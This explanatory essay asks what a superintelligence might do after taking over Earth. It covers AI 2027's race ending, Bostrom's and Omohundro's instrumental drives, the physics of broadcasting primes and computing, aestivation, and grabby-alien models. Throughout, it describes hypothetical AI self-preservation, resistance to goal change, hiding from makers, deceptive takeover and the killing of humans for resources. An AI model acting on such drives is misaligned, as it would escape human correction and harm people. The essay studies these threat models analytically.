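# What a superintelligence might do after taking over Earth: possible goals, from broadcasting prime numbers to building particle accelerators

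## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most writing about the danger of building one is about how it might escape human control, and little of it covers what the AI would do afterward. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of AI development with two alternative endings, goes a little further. Its "race" ending closes with a description of the solar system in 2035, five years after an AI has killed nearly everyone.

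By then machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. Datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders have reshaped the surface of the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts of the research and excitedly approving of it. All that remains of humanity is genomes and some brain scans, in a memory bank that also holds the animals and plants.

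In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland partly explain why an AI would do these things and not others. Agent-4, the AI whose wishes shape this world, is a large collective of copies. Its goals are messy, but roughly amount to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and preserving and growing its own power. It goes into space "for the resources", so the satellites are a means to something else. The office creatures exist only because they satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. The colliders could be a means to something else or satisfy a drive directly. An AI with other drives might well build the satellites and leave out the creatures, so the interesting question is which parts of this world would appear whatever the AI wanted.

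This scenario is a story, but Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. They concede that guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans is like guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, criticized the scenario as a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian article.

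In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that progress on the measurable items had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had put the real world five months ahead of the scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), using an outside estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. This evidence doesn't bear on the colliders, because forecasters can be right about when an AI will arrive and still be wrong about what it will want.

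The physics is more certain than claims about an AI's motives, which are guesses, some better argued than others. Astronomers know how far away the nearest star is and how much light the Sun gives off, and neither figure depends on what an AI wants.

### What takeover settles and what it leaves open

Takeover here means the point after which no human or rival on Earth can stop or correct the AI. It need not be violent, and people need not notice it. In *AI 2027*, humans probably lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027, but a Chinese AI remains as a competitor. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, and the public mistakes the agreement for a peace treaty. People that year live on a luxurious basic income and have cures for most diseases. Because the new AI has no rival, takeover in the sense used here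 happens in 2029, although the scenario's chapter titled "Takeover" covers 2030. The AI doesn't release its biological weapons until the middle of 2030.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger treat takeover as a stage in an AI's development. Before takeover, an AI that has turned against its makers has to fight for its own survival, perhaps by hiding on the internet. After takeover, it starts to carry out its goals. They call this later stage the "singleton", a word for an agent without serious rivals, and put a "galactic" stage after it. The order matters because an AI with the goal of counting sand and one with the goal of curing cancer might both have to hide from people before takeover, and could act on their different goals only afterwards.

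A superintelligence that had taken over Earth would be free to pursue its goals, but only within physical limits. The last lines of *AI 2027* give some distances: four light years to Alpha Centauri, twenty-five thousand to the edge of the galaxy, and probably another fifty million before anyone meets aliens. As far as anyone knows, nothing travels faster than light, so a question sent to Alpha Centauri would get no answer for eight years, and one sent to the edge of the galaxy would get none for fifty thousand.

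The same limit sets the pace of growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which supplies most of the vocabulary for the subject, works through this by imagining an AI that sends self-replicating spacecraft in every direction at some fraction of the speed of light. If the frontier moves at speed v, then after time t the AI has reached a sphere of volume (4/3)π(vt)³, and the volume it adds per year grows in proportion to t². While the frontier is crossing the Milky Way, which is a fairly flat disc, the yearly gain grows only in proportion to t. However intelligent the AI is, its territory can't keep doubling at a steady rate the way a factory economy on Earth can for a while. Eventually the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach and growth stops.

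Bostrom also notes that an AI arriving late might find the accessible resources already taken, and admits that nobody fully understands the strategy of a superintelligence unsure whether it has equals. *Prediction*, an essay on the forum site GreaterWrong, imagines an AI that wants to make as many squiggles as possible. A smart AI with this goal would want nearly all the matter in the reachable universe, so turning the Earth into squiggles straight away would be a poor plan. It would have to ask whether anything can travel faster than light and whether a superintelligence with other aims exists elsewhere. On this view, much of what follows takeover might be thinking, with little visible from outside.

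### Ends, means and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Filing a tax return, an example of Bostrom's, is about as purely instrumental as human goals get: if the government abolished the form tomorrow, hardly anyone would go on filling it in for pleasure. Yet a painter and a gambler who share no ambitions both file, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of painting and of gambling alike. (For an AI the line may be less clean. One that training has rewarded for gathering resources on every task might come to want resources for themselves.)

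Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, including superintelligence, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. His examples include an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that wants to calculate the digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

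Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this is his answer to the objection that so intelligent a mind would see that counting sand is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there might be moral facts that would move any fully rational being, and an AI could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them while still beating every human at engineering and war.

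This defence works, but partly by narrowing the thesis to a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom himself points out that the thesis doesn't show that a designer could easily give an AI any goal they liked. It also doesn't show which goals real AI systems are likely to end up with. An AI that takes over the Earth to broadcast prime numbers is coherent, but the thesis doesn't establish whether we should expect one.

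### Instrumental convergence

Even if a superintelligence could have nearly any final goal, instrumental convergence offers a way to predict some of what it would do. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, because the same few things are useful for almost any goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument before Bostrom. An early version, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), listed four "natural drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The better-known list is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. It argued that advanced AI systems would tend to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, act roughly as economists' rational agents do, protect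 their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) sums up the case for self-protection by saying that a machine that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play none once someone turns it off. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the robot cares about games it hasn't played yet. A robot that cared only about its current move would have no reason to prevent a shutdown once it had made that move. Bostrom's version states the condition explicitly, since he starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future.

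Bostrom cut the list to five. He also described cases in which each reason is weaker, but people who repeat the list often leave these cases out.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | Software with many copies can afford to lose one |
| Keeping its final goals unchanged | A future self with other goals would work for those instead | Visibly adopting a new goal may win the trust of a partner |
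| Better thinking | Better decisions succeed more often | Thinking costs time and effort, and good advice may be at hand |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Development may cost more than it returns, or threaten the agent's own stability |
| Resources | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any purpose | They may be too expensive to reach, or rivals may hold them |

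*AI 2027* gives an example of the first exception. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, which happens to them constantly during research, but the collective protects itself as a company might.

After a takeover, some of the table's exceptions no longer apply on Earth, because they concern partners and rivals and the AI has none left there. But some familiar motives for accumulating wealth, such as impressing others, also disappear. Bostrom still thinks it "entirely unwarranted" to guess that the AI would settle for enough computers to run its own mind. Mature technology can turn matter and energy into nearly anything, and the AI need build only one successful self-replicating probe to begin collecting them across a large part of the universe. Even an AI that cared about a single planet could use the rest of the cosmos to defend it and to build computers that work out how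 best to run it.

Omohundro and Bostrom differ on how consistent a superintelligence's preferences would be, and the difference matters more after a takeover. Omohundro uses the economists' definition of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a value, weights it by its probability, and picks the action with the highest sum. In a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles and burns fuel, and anyone who notices can take its money. He expected a self-improving AI to fix such flaws even before anybody exploited them, provided the repair took few resources. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that expects nobody to exploit it loses little by being somewhat inconsistent. After a takeover, nobody on Earth is left to exploit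 the superintelligence. The wasted fuel is still a reason for consistency, but a weaker one, and it seems quite possible that a superintelligence would be less consistent than the theory assumes.

### Four questions for every goal

Physics helps most with the question of how much energy and matter a goal can use. A radio transmitter needs a power station or two, whereas Agent-4's pursuit of research and resources has no obvious limit, which explains the rings around the Sun.

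A bounded goal can be fully met with a limited amount of resources or time, while an unbounded goal can always be better met with more. A goal that looks bounded can still give an AI endless work. Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly, so its expected utility is 0.999. Another inspection might raise that to 0.9999. If the AI has no reason to avoid inspecting, even this tiny gain is worth pursuing, and it can always inspect again. An AI with even a mild preference for leaving things alone would stop at some point, because the gain from another inspection would become too small to outweigh that preference.

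Part of the question is what the AI must secure before it pursues its goal. Takeover protects it from people and from rivals on Earth, but not from a failing power supply, errors in its own copies or any life that may exist around other stars. A project that takes a million years needs much more protection than one that takes an afternoon.

The last question is what happens to people. Bostrom writes that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". After a takeover the threat mostly disappears, since by definition nobody can stop the AI any more, but the AI would still have a use for the resources. In *AI 2027* the AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills the remaining humans for their land when they become too much of an impediment to further building. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also note that if Earth were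 special to Agent-4, the AI could preserve it and take its material from Mercury and the asteroids. An AI that cared only a little about people might likewise decide that sparing them was worth the extra trouble.

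## Broadcasting prime numbers

A superintelligence that has taken over Earth might want to broadcast prime numbers into space. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. As a final goal, broadcasting primes is about as pointless as Bostrom's example of counting grains of sand. It also sounds just as harmless, because it seems to require only a transmitter and a list of primes.

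Scientists who search for life around other stars have long suggested primes as a way for one civilization to show another that it exists, because no known natural process emits them in order. Regular pulses wouldn't be enough, because stars can produce them too. In 1967 astronomers at Cambridge picked up a radio source so regular that they nicknamed it LGM, for "little green men", but it turned out to be a pulsar, a spinning neutron star. No known star emits two pulses, then three, then five, then seven, then eleven. A long run of primes is also very unlikely to arise by chance. Someone who marked every number from 1 to 100 as prime or not prime by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 10³⁰ tries. The nearest natural example is probably the periodical cicada, which comes out of the ground every 13 or 17 years, but each brood sticks to a single number.

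In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), radio astronomers pick up pulses from the direction of the star Vega that count out primes, and they soon conclude that somebody built the transmitter. In 1974, astronomers used primes to indicate the layout of a message they sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. The message had 1,679 bits and took just under three minutes to send. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, a listener can arrange the bits in a rectangle in only two ways. A grid 23 bits wide and 73 high gives a set of crude pictures, including a human figure, while the other grid gives a jumble.

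An AI whose final goal was to broadcast prime numbers wouldn't care whether anyone recognized them, unlike an AI that signaled to gain something from a listener.

### What one broadcast would take

There are 78,498 primes below one million. The simplest code represents each prime by that number of pulses, from two for the first to 999,983 for the last. Sending all 37,550,402,023 pulses at one per second would take about 1,190 years. A one-second pause after each prime, to separate it from the next, would add less than a day.

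Binary is much faster. Every number below a million fits in 20 binary digits, so the list takes 1,569,960 bits, or 18 days at one bit a second. The AI could also go through the numbers from one to a million in order, sending a 1 for each prime and a 0 for every other number. That takes a million bits, or less than 12 days, and half as long if it skips the even numbers. A superintelligence would immediately notice these faster methods, but if its goal specified counted pulses, it would have to keep a transmitter safe and running for twelve centuries.

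*Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (Benford, Benford and Benford, 2008) estimates the price of a transmitter that aliens might notice from across the galaxy, based on what antennas and microwave sources cost on Earth. The signal's strength depends on the transmitter's power multiplied by the antenna's area, because a larger antenna focuses the same power into a narrower beam. If each extra watt and each extra square meter has a fixed price, the power and the antenna cost the same amount in the cheapest design.

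With cheap short-pulse sources, a beacon with a range of 1,900 light-years would cost about $1.3 billion, and one with a range of about 19,000 light-years would cost $13.1 billion. Benford and colleagues put the cost of large physics projects such as the Large Hadron Collider at around $10 billion. The larger beacon's power peaks at 218 gigawatts, but if it transmits only 1% of the time, it averages about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The ranges are less certain than the costs because they assume the listener has built an antenna as large as the transmitter's.

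A narrow beam can't cover the whole sky at once, so Benford and colleagues would sweep it along the band of the Milky Way, where 90% of the galaxy's stars lie in 9% of the sky. In one of their examples, a sweep takes a year and the beam rests on each spot for 1.2 seconds. At one pulse a second, a listener would get about one pulse a year, and the counted list would take more than 30 billion years, over twice the age of the universe. The binary list would need two sweeps at a million bits a second, which is about what the beacon's bandwidth allows. Only a fairly close listener could make out a signal at that rate.

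People could broadcast prime numbers now for the price of a big physics experiment. An AI that wanted only to do this would have little reason to take over the Earth, except to stop people from switching off the transmitter.

### How much depends on the wording

Here are three goals that a careless designer might treat as the same:

1. Send the list of primes below one million once.
2. Be as certain as possible that the list was sent.
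3. Send as many primes as possible, as far as possible, for as long as possible.

Sending the list of primes once looks like a bounded goal, but sending as many primes as possible is plainly unbounded. Making certain that the list was sent may also have no end, even though it seems like a conscientious way of sending it once. As with recounting the 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example, every new check can use up more resources.

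An AI broadcasting prime numbers could easily check the arithmetic, because any composite number below a million has a prime factor below 1,000, and there are only 168 of those to try. It would be harder to confirm that the hardware had sent the right numbers. A stray particle might have flipped a bit in memory, or an amplifier might have failed for a microsecond. The AI couldn't catch up with the signal to inspect it, since the signal travels at the speed of light. It would have to put receivers in the beam's path and send the list again, and it would wait more than eight years for a report from Alpha Centauri. The receivers might also be faulty, and so might whatever it built to check them.

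Bostrom also mentions that a superintelligence may think it fairly likely that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. In that case it never really broadcast the list of primes, and it's hard to see how any amount of equipment inside the simulation could establish whether the AI is in one. The AI might give up on the question as hopeless, or it might start guessing what the simulators want.

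As with the paperclips, even a slight reluctance to check again would eventually end the checking, and its exact size has little effect on the number of checks. Suppose that the AI values success at 1, begins with a doubt of one in a thousand, and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt with each check. The first check adds 0.0009 in expected value and the second adds 0.00009. If the AI counts each check as a loss of one billionth, it stops after the sixth, and reducing that loss to one trillionth adds only three more checks.

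The AI will limit the resources it uses on checks only if its goal includes some reason to. An AI that cares only about the list has no other use for the Sun's energy, so it loses nothing by using it all on checks. If the designer adds a penalty for checking, the penalty also has to depend on the resources each check uses. With a fixed penalty per check, a single check could involve a receiver made out of the planet Mercury.

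The AI might instead settle for good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If it wanted at least a 99% chance that the list had gone out, it could send the list once and shut down. But it could also surround every nearby star with receivers, since that plan clears 99% too. Satisficing permits the modest plan without requiring it. Something else would have to tip the choice, such as a habit of taking the first workable plan that comes up. (A lazy superintelligence would be fairly safe in this respect.)

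Deadlines seem to address the problem more directly. Suppose the AI wants the list sent by noon on Friday and puts no value on anything that happens later. Checking is useful only while the AI can still fix any mistake it finds, so it has no reason to check after noon. Before then, it has a reason to use every resource it can reach, although it can't reach very far by Friday. It might also doubt its clock. And a deadline doesn't help if the AI values feeling certain more than sending the list, since it could keep raising its certainty on Saturday.

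Bostrom's argument applies to a fairly special kind of agent, one that maximizes expected utility, has a single goal and doesn't count its own effort as a loss. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be like that. If it were, the wording "send the list once" wouldn't by itself limit its efforts, because it would try to make the probability that the list goes out once as high as possible.

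### From transmitter to computer

An AI that wants to send as many primes as possible will never run out of them, since Euclid proved that there are infinitely many. But they get scarcer as numbers get larger. About one in 14 numbers near one million is prime, compared with about one in 230 numbers with a hundred digits. Small primes take so little computing to find that at first the transmitter would limit how fast the AI could send them, but very large ones take a lot. In 2024 a volunteer project found a prime with 41 million digits after years of searching. Written in binary, it is 136,279,841 ones in a row. A listener would probably learn nothing from such a long run of identical pulses, but the AI's goal is to send primes, whether or not anyone understands them.

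Like Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi forever, this AI would mostly be computing, so more computers would always further its goal. Bostrom's warning about the pi AI also applies here. Such an AI might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, but it would destroy them once it expected to get more digits that way.

According to the Landauer limit, erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure puts a memory cell that might have held a 0 or a 1 into one known state, and the disorder the cell loses must pass to its surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that captured all of it could erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at that temperature.

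Waste heat makes it hard to do much better, because the computers have to radiate away all the energy they use. A swarm of them at the Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating the Sun's whole output from its outer side, would settle at about 394 kelvin, or 120 °C, and could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Computers farther out would run cooler, but putting them a hundred times farther from the Sun would only reduce their temperature to a tenth, allowing ten times as many erasures a second.

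The AI could also try to avoid erasing information. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes how a computer could keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards until its memory is as it was at the start. In principle this takes no energy beyond what is needed to set up the input and write down the output. But errors still occur, and correcting them means erasing information. This method can't save the energy used for the broadcast, which has to be radiated away.

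Karl von Wendt's essay *Prediction* extends the argument to nearly every goal. Von Wendt argues that more intelligence will help an uncontrollable AI achieve whatever it wants, so unless its goal has a time limit, it will first turn the Earth into a giant computer. Life would die out because the AI wanted no interference, because no room was left, or because of the heat. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so an Earth that gave off ten times as much heat as it does now would have to radiate at about 450 kelvin (180 °C).

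One commenter objected that a solid ball is the worst possible shape for a computer, because it has the least surface for its volume and so sheds heat badly. The commenter suggested putting computers in orbit around the Sun instead and building them from asteroids. Von Wendt answered that the computer was meant to cover only the Earth's surface, that the planet's internal heat could supply the power, and that a swarm around the Sun might well come later. The commenter has the stronger case, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and its internal heat reaches the surface at less than a three-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight arrives. An AI that wanted computing power would soon look elsewhere for most of it. That makes the Earth less valuable to the AI than von Wendt suggests, though it would still be the nearest large source of material and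 would already have factories.

Another commenter doubted that intelligence stays useful without limit, since even a perfect chess player loses to a human master if it starts with a big enough handicap. On this view, the AI would learn what it needed and then build factories. Von Wendt replied that some tasks, such as calculating pi, can always be done better with more computing. The commenter may well be right about an AI that makes squiggles, because there is presumably a best way to make one and the AI might find it, but von Wendt's reply holds for an AI that searches for primes. The same commenter worried that some part of a large enough computing system would eventually glitch and revolt. Von Wendt's remedy was to double-check everything and build in spare capacity, which would require even more hardware.

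A third objection was that the AI might be impatient and value primes now above primes later. Suppose it discounts the future by 1% a year. A prime sent in a thousand years is then worth about 1/23,000 of a prime sent today. If waiting let the AI move from using the sunlight that falls on Earth to using the Sun's whole output, about two billion times as much, it would be worth waiting up to about 2,100 years. So even a fairly impatient AI might put off its broadcast for centuries. Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop it from expanding either. As Bostrom points out, an AI that discounts the future gives less weight to what a probe would gain in the distant future, but also less weight to the resources it would spend launching that probe in the distant future.

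### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's formula makes the minimum energy needed to erase a bit proportional to temperature, so an AI could get more computing out of each joule by waiting for the universe to cool. The background radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will approach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in some 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Converting the Earth's mass into energy could then power more computing than converting the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues call this strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as a reason why we see no aliens.

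The full 10³⁰-fold gain is not very practical. Near the minimum temperature, a civilization as wide as a galaxy supercluster would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider a hundred-millionth of a kelvin more realistic. The background reaches that temperature in about 270 billion years, which would give a gain of roughly 270 million times over today. Waiting also wastes little fuel, because a typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its life. An AI that could convert matter directly into energy might therefore let the stars burn.

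Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the case for waiting wrongly assumes a computer must dump its disorder into the background radiation. The universe today is full of hot things near cold things. An engine between a hot block and a cold one can power the erasing of bits and push their disorder into the colder block until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the blocks were at the start, not on the temperature of empty space, so the AI loses nothing by starting today.

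On this account, a civilization benefits from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up, meaning that everything has reached the same temperature. The objection seems right, at least for the simplified universe that both sides assume. Bennett and colleagues warn that in a realistic cosmology, waiting might not help even after that point.

The dispute makes little difference to anyone living on a planet that the AI wants, because the civilization expands first in both accounts. Sandberg and colleagues have it go quiet afterwards, while Bennett and colleagues have it keep working and add that a cooling universe gives it one more reason to seize as much matter as possible. Only a bounded goal would change the first step. Sandberg and colleagues remark that civilizations with such goals might be content to stay at home and wait, though this would be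 risky if they had expansive neighbors.

The expansion of the universe will cut typical galaxy clusters off from one another in about 120 billion years, well before space cools to even a hundred-millionth of a kelvin. An AI that wanted its primes to travel as far as possible would therefore have to start broadcasting early, with the primes it already had. It could save some of its fuel to look for larger primes later, when space is colder.

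### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known story about an AI that uses up everything for mathematics also concerns primes. Textbooks credit the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with suggesting that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the version in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible.

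The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If true, it limits how far the number of primes below a given value can be from the standard estimate. For one million, the estimate is 78,628 primes, about 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error there is under about 550, and that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the value.

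Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described a staff member asking the company's AI model Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the zeros lie on the line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with Claude over about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof extends to a generalized version of the hypothesis. This would be useful to an AI searching for primes, because a fast primality test that Gary Miller devised in the 1970s is always correct if the generalized version is true.

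The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be a poor example of a problem that needs a solar system's worth of computers. Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains, but it can't have been more than existed on Earth in 2026.

The argument still holds, since it never depended on how hard this particular problem was. Minsky and Bostrom imagined an agent that wanted the answer above everything else and could take whatever it liked, whereas Claude worked with a mathematician who steered the search, on computers that a company controlled. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". That seems fair if the proof is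 taken as a sign of what AI can do, but we can learn very little from it about what an AI would do with a solar system.

The proof is a real case of people deciding how much checking is enough. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it is 17 million lines long. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explained why they trusted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

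Computronium wouldn't remove the doubt about that last condition, because Kurt Gödel showed that set theory, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence after one day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science. Both are willing to stop while a little doubt remains, probably because they have other things to do.

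## Contacting and bargaining with other superintelligences

An AI might also broadcast prime numbers hoping for a reply, because a distant superintelligence could have something to trade or be a threat worth dealing with early. Contact would then be an instrumental goal, so the AI would stop seeking it as soon as it expected contact to do more harm than good.

### Whether anyone is within reach

Humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this to estimate how far away other expanding civilizations are. It starts from a standard model of how intelligent life evolves, in which getting from dead matter to a technological species probably took several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable.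 The chance of completing n such steps within time T is proportional to Tⁿ.

If n is 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable a thousand times as long as Earth is 10¹⁸ times as likely to produce a civilization. Some small stars will burn about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If planets around them can support life, nearly all civilizations should appear there in the far future, which makes it odd that we exist only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

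Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing a deadline for new civilizations to appear. In their model, some civilizations, called "grabby", expand and take over the space around them, which prevents new ones from arising there. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen before the space filled up. The model assumes that grabby civilizations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

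Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilizations depends on three numbers. The timing of events in Earth's history suggests that the first, the number of hard steps, is between 3 and 12. They estimate the second, the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, by treating today as a typical date for one to start. They infer the third, the speed of expansion, from astronomers not having seen any. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light gets here after a billion years and its frontier after two billion, so anyone here could see it coming for a billion years. At nine tenths of the speed of light, that period shrinks to about 110 million years. Slowly expanding civilizations would be visible from most places like Earth, so they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half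 the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At today's density of galaxies, a cube holding that many would be between 370 million and 2.5 billion light-years wide, which is roughly the distance between neighboring civilizations. An AI that took over the Earth and expanded would be another grabby civilization, and it would probably meet one of the others in 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario where civilizations expand at half the speed of light, though, 1% of first meetings happen within 19 million years.

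Civilizations that never expand might be closer, but Hanson and colleagues give little reason to expect any. Even if each of these quiet civilizations lasts a million years, we could expect one to be active in our galaxy now only if there were more than ten million of them for every grabby one.

The assumption that grabby civilizations are easy to see is probably the weakest part of the model. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the evidence against civilizations that use most of a galaxy's energy doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, we couldn't infer anything about the civilizations' speed from the empty sky, and astronomers should look for faint circular borders. Quiet expansion could be a bigger problem for the model if the machines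 left young planets alone. They would then set no deadline for civilizations like ours to appear, and our early arrival would need another explanation.

Planets around small stars may be bad for life, since many suffer from flares or always keep the same side facing their star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Expansion might also stall. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that civilizations with development problems like ours couldn't sustain exponential growth. That objection is weaker here, because a frontier can move at constant speed without exponential growth.

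In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think it quite possible that nobody else is out there. People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying their best guesses for several factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. This can mislead, as a toy example shows. Suppose the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilizations and practically no chance of being empty. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time, because sometimes several factors are low at once.

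Sandberg and colleagues, using their own ranges for the factors in the Drake equation, give a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These figures don't account for our failure to find aliens. Including it raises the first to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. Failed radio searches raise the figures only slightly, but the apparent lack of alien settlers in our galaxy raises them a lot.

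The two papers' conclusions are similar for the Milky Way, since one grabby civilization for every 100,000 galaxies or more means our galaxy almost certainly has none. They differ about more distant galaxies, where Hanson and colleagues' numbers hold only if a deadline explains why we are early. Most of Sandberg and colleagues' uncertainty is about how often life begins. A superintelligence could study that in a chemistry laboratory, and it might learn more about its neighbors that way than from its first million years of transmitting signals.

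### Reasons to send a signal

If the AI concludes that it probably has neighbors, it might announce its strength to deter them from expanding into territory it wants. A statement would be easy to fake. A signal that takes the whole output of a star to send would be better evidence, since only someone who controls a star could send it. But the signal would also reveal to a stronger neighbor how weak the sender was when it sent it. And if the AI expands at close to the speed of light, the announcement will arrive only shortly before its spacecraft.

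It might instead offer to trade information, the only thing that makes much sense to exchange across hundreds of millions of light-years. Two superintelligences that had each worked out most of mathematics and physics would have little to teach each other about either, but neither could deduce what had happened in the other's part of the universe. The most valuable information the AI could offer might therefore be records of what evolved on Earth, including humans.

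A superintelligence could also use messages to spread. A message travels at the speed of light and needs no spacecraft. If the receiver follows instructions to build a machine that shares the sender's goals, the sender gains territory just by transmitting. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, point out that sending a malicious message would take fewer resources than sending battleships. They ask whether human recipients could make sure a message was harmless.

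People can print a simple picture and look at it, so any harm would have to come from its meaning. A long message full of diagrams and equations practically requires a computer. If the sender has compressed it, the receiver has to run the sender's instructions to unpack it. Even TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, is a full programming language, so a message written in it could carry a virus.

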